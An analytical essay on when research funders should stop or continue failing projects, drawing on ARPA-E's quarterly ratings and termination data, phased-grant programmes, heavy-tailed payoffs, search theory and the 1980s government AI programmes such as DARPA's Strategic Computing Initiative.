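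The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, manages its projects unusually closely. It has funded high-risk energy technology since 2009, and Congress modelled it on DARPA, the defence research agency that funded the early internet. The law that governs ARPA-E, *42 U.S.C. § 16538*, makes its director responsible for "terminating programs" that are not achieving their goals. A programme is a group of projects aimed at one technical problem, with perhaps $30 million divided among ten teams. Programme directors, who rank below the director, design the programmes, choose the projects and must recommend when to restructure or end them.

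The law sets no limit on how many milestones a project may miss. Congress wanted ARPA-E to start projects quickly and "just as quickly terminate or restructure" those that missed their milestones, according to the congressional report on the original 2007 act, quoted in the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). ARPA-E has sometimes closed whole programmes. According to FYI, a science policy news service, several that had looked potentially transformational ended early because they could not reach their milestones.

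Once ARPA-E selects a project, the programme director and the researchers spend about 90 days negotiating a budget and a work plan with go/no-go points. The average award is $2.3 million, and most larger projects last about three years. The two sides usually sign a cooperative agreement, which lets the agency intervene in the research at any time. Every quarter the researchers report their progress, and the programme director gives the project a colour:

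- **Green:** the project is meeting its milestones.
- **Yellow:** it has missed some but can recover.
- **Red:** it has missed major go/no-go milestones and may not recover.

The National Academies' consultants, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, analysed these ratings for the agency's first six years. Programme directors rated 55% of project-quarters green, 38% yellow and 7% red. Ratings tended to persist:

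| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A red project that continued therefore had about a one-in-three chance of a better rating three months later. If these rates applied regardless of a project's history, 26% of red projects would be red after a year and 28% would be green. These figures overstate the prospects of red projects in general, because projects that ARPA-E ended have no next rating and the table covers only those that staff kept, presumably because they thought they could save them.

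Ending a project is less automatic at ARPA-E than in venture capital. ARPA-E sets aside the money for a whole project at the start, in case Congress cuts the agency's funding in a later year. Later years therefore need no new money, so a programme director who has lost faith in a project has to propose ending it.

### How many projects ended early

ARPA-E ended 25 projects early. The National Academies report this as 25 of "440 completed projects", or about 6%, but say elsewhere that the agency had started only 471 projects by the end of 2015 and that 234 of them had finished. The 440 must therefore include many projects that were still running and that ARPA-E could still have stopped. If terminated projects count as finished, all 25 are among the 234, and the rate is about 11%. This is a better estimate of the share of finished projects that ended early.

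Most projects that got into serious trouble survived. Of the 25 projects that ARPA-E terminated, 22 were rated red at the end, but 39% of all projects had at least one red quarter. That is about 90 projects if the percentage refers to the 234 and about 170 if it refers to the 440, so ARPA-E terminated between one in eight and one in four of the projects that were ever rated red.

If ARPA-E had ended every project with two red quarters in a row, it would have stopped roughly 26% of its projects (the 39% that went red, multiplied by the 66% chance of staying red), far more than it did. The National Academies defend the agency's discretion by pointing out that a lead scientist may fall ill for a few months, and that some projects with consecutive red quarters recovered and ran to full term. This is a fair objection to automatic termination, but a weaker one to automatic review. In the product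 experiments by Boulding and colleagues, a stopping rule worked best when someone other than the manager had written it. At ARPA-E, the person making the judgement has often designed the programme and picked the project.

Programme directors also have personal reasons to avoid ending projects. Jennifer Gerbi, ARPA-E's acting director from 2021 to 2023, explains in *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the leader of a failing project may be a programme director's peer, or a past or prospective employer. Programme directors serve three-year terms and then return to universities or companies, so they may soon need a job from the people whose funding they control. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, see the short terms as an advantage, because staff with no long career at the agency have no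 reason to build a record of safe choices. Short terms could therefore make programme directors more willing to start risky projects but also more lenient when those projects fail.

Gerbi says programme directors' main incentive to close a project is that they can spend the remaining money on a more promising one. This brings *A* back into the decision. It also gives the director a new project to show for an unpopular choice, which a manager who had to return unspent money to the treasury would not have.

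### When the milestones change

A project can leave the red category because its research improves or because its milestones become easier. ARPA-E created or deleted milestones in at least 45% of projects, and in 17% of projects it did so in a quarter or more of the periods measured. The real share of projects with changed milestones is higher, because the agency's database does not record changes to the target or due date of an existing milestone. The average project also gained half a year and $0.2 million, or about 9% of the average award. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) found that ARPA-E was more likely to expand a project's budget or length than to cut it.

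These figures could reflect either learning or escalation. When a team misses a milestone, the programme director tries to find out why, and may lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. When a team meets one easily, the programme director may make later ones harder. Nobody can know which targets are realistic at the start of novel research, so a plan that never changed would suggest that the agency was ignoring results. But a programme director who wanted to protect a favourite project would make many of the same changes.

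The continuation rule distinguishes the two cases. A hypothetical battery project needs another $1 million and has a 10% chance of reaching a target that would make the battery worth $20 million. The expected net value of continuing is 0.1 × $20 million − $1 million = $1 million. Tests then show that the team cannot reach this target but has a 40% chance of reaching an easier one.

| Value of a battery that meets the easier target | Value of continuing | Right decision |
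|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.4 × 5 − 1 = $1 million | Change the milestone and continue |
| $2 million | 0.4 × 2 − 1 = −$0.2 million | Stop |

In both cases the team is now more likely to meet its milestone, so its ratings will probably improve. The agency can judge whether to continue only from the value of the easier target, which ARPA-E often has a reasonable basis for estimating. Its 2010 grid electricity storage programme required projects to aim for a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, a level that Azoulay and colleagues say would transform the electricity industry. A team that could reach only $200 might have made real technical progress and still end up with a battery that few power companies would buy.

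ARPA-E's records do not show how often its staff made this second calculation. The National Academies note that a proper study would need the reason for each change and a comparison group, and the agency did not systematically record reasons. Later review would be possible if staff wrote a brief note whenever a milestone changed, explaining why it had changed and why the new one was still worth the remaining cost.

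Some evidence suggests that staff responded to bad news. Azoulay and colleagues report that projects with good ratings were likely to receive larger budgets, and that projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early. Goldstein and Kearney found in 2020 that changes to budgets and timelines responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. If staff had ignored failure, the pattern would have been the opposite. However, extending a late project is also a response to poor performance, so this finding does not rule out escalation. These studies also share authors and use the same internal data, so they do not independently confirm each other.

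Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects whose timeline or budget ARPA-E had cut were less likely to produce short-term results, such as publications or patents, than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. The comparison doesn't show whether ARPA-E ​cut weaker projects or whether the cuts themselves reduced output. A team that planned for three years but had to stop after two, for example, may have scheduled the decisive experiment or the writing for the third.

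On balance, the ARPA-E data show that the agency noticed failure and sometimes acted on it, but more often gave troubled projects extra time. That could still be the right policy if a few projects supply most of the benefit. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020), David Danielson, the agency's first programme director, counts three companies that grew out of ARPA-E projects and were together worth about $8.5 billion, compared with the $3.3 billion the agency had spent since it began. Investors' valuations do not measure public benefit, and other backers also funded these companies. Still, wrongly ending one such project could have lost more than ARPA-E spent on all the red quarters.

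### When a programme director leaves

Programme directors serve three-year terms and projects last about as long, so most projects change directors. Of the projects studied, 70% had at least one change, and the average was 0.89 changes per project. The National Academies found no sign that these changes did harm, after accounting for the type of organisation, the initial award and the planned length. Projects that changed directors were no more likely to end early or finish red, and no less likely to finish green. They were more likely to lead to a patent application. Technical contractors who stay with a project can help a new director take over.

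This is reassuring for a funder worried about losing knowledge, but it is hard to reconcile with the studies of banks, where new managers were quicker to admit bad loans. If ARPA-E's programme directors had been protecting their own choices, we would expect their successors to have ended more projects.

New programme directors may have had little to uncover, since researchers report every quarter and other staff can see the ratings. But the comparison may also have missed a real effect. With only 25 terminations, it could have detected only a large difference. It is also biased, because a project that ends after one year has had less time to change programme directors than one that runs for three. This would make changes of director look less common among terminated projects, and could hide a tendency for new directors to stop more projects. Adjusting for planned length does not remove this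 bias, because terminated projects ended early. The same bias could explain the extra patents, since a project that ran longer had more time both to change directors and to produce patents.

A better test would follow each project quarter by quarter and measure whether it became more likely to end just after a new programme director arrived. It could also compare projects that programme directors had chosen despite their reviewers' advice with the rest. Goldstein and Kearney found in 2024 that about half of ARPA-E's projects had scores too low to be selected by ranking alone, and that these did as well as the others on short-term measures. A programme director who has overruled the reviewers has more to lose if the project fails, so a change of director should make the most difference to these projects.

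### Programmes with a second gate

Other funders separate the phases more sharply, so that a project stops unless someone approves the next one.

| Programme | First phase | Second phase | What happens at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy small-business awards | About $150,000 | About $1 million | First-phase winners apply again and compete |
| Phased awards at the US National Institutes of Health | Up to two years | Usually up to three more years | Staff check progress against agreed milestones |
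| Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges Explorations | $100,000 | Up to $1 million | Successful grantees can apply for more |
| Development Innovation Ventures, at the US aid agency USAID | Small pilot | Larger tests, then expansion | Applicants need stronger evidence for larger awards |

Development Innovation Ventures least resembled a series of tests taken in order, because applicants who already had good evidence could start with a larger award. The health institutes' awards are most like a single grant with a break in it, since a project that meets its milestones does not have to compete again.

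The small-business programme offers the clearest evidence on what each phase achieves. In 2017 the economist Sabrina Howell compared firms that reviewers had ranked just above and just below the cut-off for an award. These firms should be similar in quality, so later differences probably come from the money. A first-phase award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital and increased its patents and revenue. Howell concluded that the money helped firms build and test prototypes, and that the prestige of winning mattered little. The much larger second-phase award did not have the same effect on venture capital.

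This result is surprising because a second gate should direct money to the projects that have done best. It occurs partly because many firms that succeed in the first phase find private investors and never apply for the second. The government then chooses among the firms that remain, much as a start-up's existing investors may be left to fund it after outsiders have turned it down. For this programme, many small first awards might do more good than a few large second ones. This applies less to basic research, where a successful first phase seldom attracts private investors and a second grant may be the only way to continue.

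This also makes pass rates hard to compare. Suppose 100 teams finish a first phase, 30 leave because they have found other money, 20 give up, and 25 of the remaining 50 win a second award. The funder could report a pass rate of 50% of applicants or 25% of first-phase winners. Neither figure gives the share of projects that failed, and the 25% figure counts the 30 teams that succeeded in finding other money as not passing. ARPA-E's early termination rate is a different measure, because it counts only projects that staff stopped. A low pass rate does not necessarily mean that a funder is better at stopping bad projects.

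### The cost of close management

Milestones require a measurable goal. Azoulay and colleagues think ARPA-E's methods suit research with clear intermediate targets. They cite a National Institutes of Health project to revolutionise understanding of the human brain as a poor fit, because nobody can measure how much of the brain scientists understand. If a funder sets milestones for such work anyway, researchers may meet them without learning much.

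Phased grants may also make researchers more cautious. Azoulay and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of biomedical scientists of similar standing. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds "people, not projects" and lets them change direction. Scientists it supported published more high-impact papers than those with National Institutes of Health grants for predefined aims. The two funders differ in other ways, so freedom may not explain the whole gap. ARPA-E accepts researchers' loss of freedom because its programme directors do much of the exploring, by choosing unusual problems and backing several competing solutions.

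In the 1960s and 1990s, DARPA relied on broad calls for ideas and on picking the right people. Under Tony Tether, its director from 2001, it ended more projects for missing go/no-go milestones. The share of its money going to university researchers fell by half during this period, though Tether's shift towards military applications may have contributed more to the fall than the milestones did.

Close management has not given ARPA-E's start-ups an obvious commercial advantage. According to Physics Today, Goldstein and colleagues compared 25 start-ups from the agency's first awards with 1,262 other clean-energy start-ups of the same age. The ARPA-E companies patented at twice the rate after their awards. They did better in business than companies whose applications ARPA-E had rejected, but no better than start-ups that had never applied. Since ARPA-E deliberately chooses risky technologies,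 this may be a good result, but the comparison cannot measure how much stopping or redirecting projects contributed to it.

### Cancellations that have nothing to do with results

In 2025 the US government ended thousands of research grants, mostly from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Many were on subjects the new administration opposed, such as diversity or misinformation. The government also dismantled USAID, which housed Development Innovation Ventures. Courts later ordered the agencies to restore some of the grants. An agency that objects to a subject will end good and bad projects on it alike, so these cancellations are not evidence that funders had become better at stopping failing projects. They are best counted separately from other terminations in American science.

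The cancellations may also have made researchers more suspicious of phased awards, though how much is unclear. A team that accepts a phased grant risks losing later funding if its results are disappointing. If it thinks the funder might also use the gate to end the work for some other reason, it will be less willing to accept that risk and may choose shorter projects or a different funder. Researchers who expect a hostile reader also have good reason to leave bad results out of progress reports.

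In an earlier and milder episode, the Department of Energy began reviewing all its new awards in May 2017 against the priorities of a new administration. It delayed ARPA-E's awards and told the selected teams little. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2018), a report by Congress's spending watchdog, found that the department eventually approved nearly all of these awards. Teams still reported project delays and staffing difficulties, and a delay of a few months can break up a research group whose members cannot wait for their salaries.

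ARPA-E sets aside a project's full budget, which protects researchers if Congress later cuts the agency's funds, but not if the agency ends the grant. A funder can reduce the risk to researchers from termination by writing the permitted grounds for stopping into the award, giving notice, and paying for an orderly end to the work. These terms make each termination more expensive, but they give researchers more reason to believe that a project that meets its milestones will receive the rest of its money.

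## When long persistence is rational

ARPA-E's habit of giving troubled projects more time would be right if a few of them eventually paid for all the others. This is the best argument for continuing after repeated failure. It holds even if nearly every project fails, as long as the rare successes are very large and nobody can recognise them early.

### How unequal the returns are

Research and venture investment often have heavy-tailed payoffs, meaning that a very small share of projects supplies most of the total return. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) found that the top 10% of cases in its samples brought in 48% to 93% of the returns. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reports estimates from 1986 that the most valuable tenth of patents held 69% of total patent value in France, 56% in Britain and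 47% in Germany, while the least valuable half held 2% to 7%.

Investors also struggle to pick the winners at the start. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) describes a large, successful venture capital firm that lost money on nearly 60% of its investments. Its partners scored each company when they first invested, and the correlation between those scores and eventual performance was only 0.1.

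Riskier drug development projects seem to offer larger rewards. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, measured how much each new molecule differed from earlier ones. Molecules that were one standard deviation more novel were 24% less likely to win US approval, but their patents were worth about 10% more.

This is a good case for starting many risky projects but a weaker one for continuing them, because a backer who knew almost nothing at the start may know a good deal two years later. The case for continuing then depends on how well the interim results distinguish projects that will succeed from those that will fail.

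### What a halfway test must get right

Suppose a backer funds 1,000 projects that cost 1 each. One returns 1,000, nine return 50 each, and the other 990 return nothing. Together they return 1,450, so the backer makes a profit of 450 even though 99% of the projects fail.

Now suppose the backer can test each project halfway, after spending 0.5 on it, and stop the ones that do badly. The test catches 90% of the failures, which saves 891 × 0.5 = 445.5. It also stops some winners. If each winner has a chance *f* of being stopped, the backer's average gain from using the test is

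445.5 − *f* × (1,450 − 5)

Finishing the ten winners costs 5. The test helps only if it stops fewer than about 31% of those winners. If the best project pays 4,550 instead of 1,000, the total payoff rises to 5,000 and the limit falls to about 9%.

| Share of winners stopped | Average gain if the best project pays 1,000 | Average gain if it pays 4,550 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +373 | +196 |
| 10% | +301 | −54 |
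| 30% | +12 | −1,053 |
| 50% | −277 | −2,052 |

A rare large payoff therefore makes a false stop a bigger loss, as a working drug does in a clinical trial, but it doesn't make every project that fails a test worth finishing. If a test stops 5% of winners and the top payoff is 4,550, a project that fails it is worth 0.28 on average and costs another 0.5 to finish. The backer should stop it, even though it might be the one worth 4,550. If the test instead stopped winners as often as it stopped failures, a bad result would carry no information, and the backer should finish every project.

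A test that stops few winners overall can still leave the backer worse off if it is more likely to stop the best project. Suppose a test stops 10% of the ordinary winners but has a 50% chance of stopping the best project, perhaps because that project looks odd. It stops 14% of winners on average, well under the 31% limit, but with the top payoff at 1,000, the backer loses about 99 by using it.

The argument for persistence is easy to abuse because it depends heavily on the size of the largest payoff, which is usually the figure with the least evidence. Even with a test that stops only 5% of winners, a backer who believed the total payoff was above about 8,900 should finish every project, and an enthusiast can always reach such a figure by imagining a bigger prize. But if the best project really pays 500, the 1,000 projects return 950 and the backer loses money by finishing them all.

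It is hard to judge how well a backer chooses projects from several years without a hit or from a single hit. Someone who could afford only 100 of these projects, chosen at random, would miss the best one nine times out of ten. Even with 1,000 projects, if each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of the top payoff, there would be a 37% chance that none achieved it. Scherer and Harhoff likewise conclude that luck still strongly affects the results of large portfolios.

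### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, applied this reasoning to charity under the name "hits-based giving". It judged a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 premature deaths to be as promising as one certain to prevent 500. It was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected benefit was large enough.

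Open Philanthropy argued that foundations should not insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert agreement before making a grant, since the greatest successes might have met none of these conditions. Its main historical examples were the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. Foundations are well placed to take such risks because they don't need profits or votes.

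These are reasons to make a first grant. They offer little guidance on a second grant after disappointing results, when a project that began with a 10% chance of success probably has a lower one. Some of the advice may even make stopping harder, because it can leave the staff member who decides with both a friend and their own earlier choice to protect. Open Philanthropy wanted the best-informed staff member to make most of the decisions in each field, and to give strong leaders money with few conditions. It also accepted that staff would often be friends with the people they might fund, although it required them to disclose this.

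Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a newer statement of the policy, is more cautious. The organisation suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and sees this as a practical reason to favour safer grants. It does not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. Its staff forecast each grant's chances and later check the forecasts. Among the disappointments it names are its grants for gene drives, a genetic technique for controlling malaria, which have advanced the science but not yet saved lives.

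A list of successes and disappointments does not establish a success rate. The online post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out a study to answer that question.

### How long to keep searching

Economists and statisticians have worked out how long someone should search when each attempt costs money and may reveal something better. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman imagined a searcher facing a row of closed boxes. Opening a box costs money and reveals a prize, and the searcher can keep only the best prize found. Weitzman gave each box a score, the size of prize in hand at which opening the box would no longer be worthwhile. For a box that costs *c* to open and has a chance *p* of containing a prize *V*, and is otherwise empty, the score is

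*V* − *c*/*p*

The searcher should open the boxes in order of their scores, and stop once the best prize found so far exceeds the score of every unopened box. A safe box that costs 1 to open and has a 50% chance of containing 10 scores 8. A long shot that costs 1 and has a 4% chance of containing 100 scores 75. The searcher should open the long shot first, even though its average value after the cost of opening is lower (3, compared with 4). A searcher who finds the 100 has no reason to open the safe box, but one who starts with the safe box and finds the 10 should still try the long shot.

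Weitzman's rule supports persistence across projects. After one long shot fails, the searcher may be right to try another, but gains nothing by paying again to investigate a project already found to be worthless.

Most research projects reveal their prospects gradually. In 1981 Kevin Roberts and Weitzman studied projects that cost money at every stage and pay only at the end. They showed that a backer may be right to begin a project that would lose money on average if the backer had to finish it, because the early stages provide information about whether to continue. The same option to abandon a project makes staged financing worthwhile.

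Another approach applies to methods that people can try repeatedly. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed how to give each method a score, now called the Gittins index, so that the best choice is always the method with the highest score. For a method that either succeeds or fails, an alternative whose success rate is known would be equally attractive if that rate equaled the index, given that one can drop the uncertain method later.

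The table shows the index for a new method about which nothing is known, so every success rate is equally likely at first. It assumes one attempt a year, with a success next year worth 90% of one this year.

| Failures so far, with no success | Expected chance that the next attempt succeeds | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 38% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 25% |

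Suppose a laboratory has a method that works 45% of the time and is testing a new one. After the new method fails once, its next attempt has only a 33% chance of success, but the laboratory should still try it again because a success would suggest that it had found a better method to use for years. After a second failure, the new method's index falls below 45%, so the laboratory should go back to the old method, and a third attempt would be escalation. An outsider who compared only the chances of immediate success would mistake the second attempt for escalation too.

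### Tolerating failure without keeping the failed project

Researchers may not follow the best search plan if failure could cost them their jobs. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models a worker who can use a conventional method with a known success rate or try a new one over two periods. Suppose the conventional method works half the time, and the new one has an estimated chance *q* of working, which rises to 70% after one success. A worker who tries the new method first, and switches to the conventional one only if it fails, averages 1.2*q* + 0.5 successes, compared with 1 from using the conventional method twice. The new method is therefore worth trying if *q* is above about 42%, even when its initial chance of working is lower than the conventional method's.

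In this plan, the worker drops the new method after a single failure, so the tolerance Manso recommends is for the worker rather than the method. A worker who expects to lose pay or be dismissed after an early failure will choose the conventional method, so the employer should tolerate or even reward early failure and pay well for later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds should earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The employer must also give prompt feedback so that the worker knows when to switch.

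The threat of dismissal discourages idleness, but it also discourages exploration. Where the second effect is stronger, Manso finds that an employer can gain by promising to keep people even when dismissing them would later be cheaper. A funder could likewise be right to pay for a year of work that is not worth its cost by the time the year begins. This is the best defence of funding that looks like escalation. But the funder has to make the promise before the researcher chooses what to try, because the promise is meant to influence that choice. A funder that thinks of this argument only after bad news is too late to do so, although keeping its word may still encourage other researchers.

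People don't always believe such promises. Manso describes how Bank of America set a target failure rate of 30% for a team testing new services in its branches. Only 10% of the team's experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the rest of the bank might not accept the team if it failed too often.

A laboratory experiment by Ederer and Manso, reported in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, supports the model. People who were not penalized for early failure and were rewarded for later success innovated more and performed better than people on fixed wages or ordinary performance pay.

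As mentioned earlier, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with scientists who had won early-career prizes and relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI appointed scientists for five years and typically renewed them at least once. The first review was lenient and the second was stricter. Scientists whom HHMI dropped received two more years of funding while they looked for support elsewhere. A typical NIH grant ran for three to five years.

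The preferred estimate is that the Howard Hughes programme raised its scientists' output of papers by 39% and their output of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that attracted fewer citations than their least-cited paper from before their appointment. One would expect more hits and more flops from people taking bigger risks, and the scientists' subjects also became more novel, which fits this explanation. However, the institute did not choose its scientists at random, and its money and prestige may explain part of the result.

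These scientists could drop an unpromising idea and keep their funding, so the study is better evidence for continuing to fund able researchers than their individual projects.

Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, come closer to testing persistence with projects. They measured venture capitalists' tolerance by their willingness to keep investing in companies that were doing badly. Companies with more tolerant investors were more innovative, especially where the risk of failure was high. But the sample included only companies that had gone public, not those that tolerant investors funded for years before they failed, so the study cannot show whether the gains from tolerance outweighed the losses.

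Tolerance of failure also affects which projects begin. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (2013), and again in their 2015 paper, that investors who commit to tolerating failure avoid the most radical projects, because those are the ones they would most want to be free to stop. A promise of patience can therefore encourage researchers to take risks while making backers less willing to fund risky projects.

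### Benefits that go to someone else

A project may be worth continuing for what others will learn from it. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) linked drug candidates to later drugs with similar molecular structures. A one-standard-deviation increase in a candidate's novelty was associated with 32% more annual revenue from its successors. Successors of unapproved candidates earned more than $16 billion a year in total, compared with about $10 billion for successors of approved drugs.

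One example is compactin, the first cholesterol-lowering statin tested in animals. The Japanese company Sankyo dropped it because of harmful effects. Merck then developed a chemically similar drug, lovastatin, which became the first approved statin in 1987. Merck earned the revenue, although Sankyo had paid for the early work.

Some of these successors may not have depended on the earlier drug, since similar molecules can have separate origins. The unapproved group also includes drugs that were still in development. But companies took fewer novel drugs into human trials in fields where competitors were more active, which suggests that they respond to the prospect of rivals benefiting.

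A foundation or public agency should count these benefits. If *K* is what others would gain from the knowledge produced by the next stage, the continuation rule becomes

*p* × *X* + *K* − *I* ≥ *A*

Continuing the project in the first worked example would lose a company 1 million on average. If the work would also give other researchers knowledge worth 1.5 million, a foundation should fund it.

*K* includes only what the next stage would add. Merck could learn from compactin even though Sankyo had stopped developing it. When an experiment has given a clear answer, publishing the result may provide most of the public benefit at a fraction of the cost of another stage.

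A shortage of money also leads companies to avoid novel drugs. Krieger and colleagues found that when Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began to cover more prescriptions, the companies that gained most developed more novel drugs, which were also more valuable on average. Spare cash seems to have helped these companies take better risks, whereas the small cancer-drug firms in Guedj and Scharfstein's study used it to continue weak projects.

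### Neural networks, messenger RNA and the cases nobody remembers

Advocates of persistence often point to neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. Interest fell after a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of simple networks, and the large government AI programmes of the 1980s mostly backed other approaches. A small group of researchers kept working on neural networks. In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

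Messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making proteins, has a similar history. The biochemist Katalin Karikó repeatedly failed to win grants in the 1990s to turn it into medicines, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her. In 2005 she and Drew Weissman showed how to alter the molecule so that it provoked less inflammation. Their work contributed to the Covid-19 vaccines and won them a Nobel Prize in 2023.

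People choose these examples because they succeeded, which creates survivorship bias. Anyone who interviewed only the backers of the ten winners among the 1,000 projects would hear that patience was rewarded, although the backers of the 990 failures had been just as patient. Some researchers have worked since 1989 on cold fusion, a supposed way to produce nuclear energy at room temperature. A group funded by Google reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of the effect.

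Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its own examples might be biased in this way. It argued that the philanthropists it named would have been on any short list of prominent funders before their successes, so it had not searched a huge number of cases to find them. This argument is partly convincing, but a large foundation makes many grants, and its success rate depends on how many of them failed.

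The two histories are also poor evidence that backers should persist, because it was mainly the researchers who persisted, often on little money, while many funders turned them away. The cases suggest that funders made some expensive mistakes in withholding support. But they don't show that a funder could have avoided these mistakes at a reasonable cost, since it would also have had to support everyone else who looked equally unpromising.

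Early tests can mislead, as they did with neural networks. The networks that disappointed people were small and had little data to learn from, so their failures were weak evidence of what much larger ones could do. Supporters of almost any failed idea can say that it needs more scale or time, but the neural-network researchers had better grounds than most because their systems were already reading handwritten cheques in the 1990s.

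Stopping can also contribute to a later success. Frankel and colleagues recount that researchers halted an HIV vaccine trial in 2013 because the vaccine did not work. It used DNA, which often broke down before reaching the cell nucleus. That finding pointed researchers towards messenger RNA, which does not need to reach the nucleus, and towards better ways of protecting it in transit.

The geneticist Mario Capecchi is a better model of rational persistence because he accepted a deadline for producing results. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso report that in 1980 reviewers at the National Institutes of Health advised him to drop a project on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put most of his grant into it anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if he had no strong results when the grant ended. He had them within four years, and he later shared a Nobel Prize.

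### Telling persistence from escalation

A backer who persists for good reasons should become less confident after bad news. The size of the change depends on how informative the news is, but a backer whose estimate stays at 50% after three clear failures isn't responding to evidence. The backer should record the projected prize as well as the odds. If the chance of success falls from 10% to 5% while the projected prize rises from 100 million to 200 million, the expected payoff is unchanged. Researchers do sometimes discover a larger use for their work, but backers should be suspicious if the projected prize grows each time the odds fall.

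Very small odds are difficult to check. A backer with 50 projects, each given a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, would probably see none succeed, whether the forecasts were right or the true chance was zero. Forecasts of intermediate results, such as whether a method will work on a harder problem within a year, can be checked much sooner.

It also helps to ask whether a new backer would take on the project today if they got the unfinished work free and paid only the remaining cost. Asking instead whether anyone would start again from nothing would lead backers to wrongly end projects that are cheap to finish. The new backer also needs to know why the original backer believed in the project. If the original backer wrote those reasons down, the new one can judge them directly instead of guessing at them from the amount spent.

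Finally, the backer should be able to name a result that would end the funding. Many backers justify another stage by what they will learn from it, but information has no value to a backer who would make the same decision regardless. A project can still deserve its last payment without such a result if the chance of success is already high enough to justify the remaining cost, and the backer should then defend the payment on those odds. If the odds are too low and no result would change the decision, the backer is escalating, however large the prize.

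## Government AI programmes of the 1980s

Three large government programmes of the 1980s are hard to judge by these tests. Japan's Fifth Generation project, America's Strategic Computing Initiative and Britain's Alvey Programme all funded AI research that achieved less than promised. AI later succeeded, but mostly through methods these programmes had neglected, so critics can accuse their backers both of continuing too long and of giving up too soon.

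Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began first, in 1982. It spent about ¥54 billion over eleven years, according to a closing report from JIPDEC, a Japanese computing body. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts this at $417 million. The American programme ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion, according to Roland and Shiman (2002), *Strategic Computing*. Britain's £350 million, five-year programme was due to end in June 1988, according to Keliher (1987), *Policy-making in information technology*.

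| Programme | Aim | Main review points | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Computers that reason from stored knowledge, using logic and many processors at once | The end of each stage of the plan | The ministry |
| Strategic Computing | "Machine intelligence", demonstrated in three military applications | Demonstrations, contract renewals and the yearly budget | DARPA's managers, or Congress by refusing money |
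| Alvey | Stronger British research and industry in AI, software, chips and human–computer interaction | The end of the five years | Ministers, by not renewing it |

### Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office at DARPA, wanted to develop chips, parallel computers and AI software together and see what they made possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed that Congress would pay only for specific products. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn thought it somewhat futile to name products in advance. Cooper prevailed, and the plan promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

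Work on these products began at the same time as the research they were supposed to use. The aerospace company Martin Marietta therefore built the vehicle largely from parts it could buy. In May 1985 the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace. Shadows, dirt tracked onto the road and low autumn sun interfered with its camera-based navigation, and the schedule slipped in 1986. DARPA had also added demonstrations, so engineers wrote software to pass them, including one program that treated the road as perfectly flat.

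In November 1987 the vehicle passed its yearly test, averaging 14 kilometres an hour against a required 10 and steering around plastic dustbins. At a review by officials and researchers the next day, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University complained that demonstrations were driving the work. DARPA quietly dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for other researchers, then cancelled the project in April 1988.

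A rule of stopping after a failed demonstration would have led DARPA to keep the vehicle, but other evidence favoured stopping. The test bed would have cost $3–4 million a year, plus about $2 million for related work, and few researchers wanted to use it. The army, its expected customer, showed little interest. Carnegie Mellon had offered to build two research vans for less than $1.2 million, and one was already running. Under the continuation rule, DARPA was probably right to stop, because the chance of a useful result was low and the alternative was good.

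DARPA's decision process was less reassuring. Kanade's university had a rival vehicle, so he was not a neutral reviewer. DARPA also cancelled the project only days after Clinton Kelly, its main champion, left the agency. This fits the evidence from banks that bad projects often end when their sponsors leave, although the computing office also had a new director who was sceptical of the whole programme.

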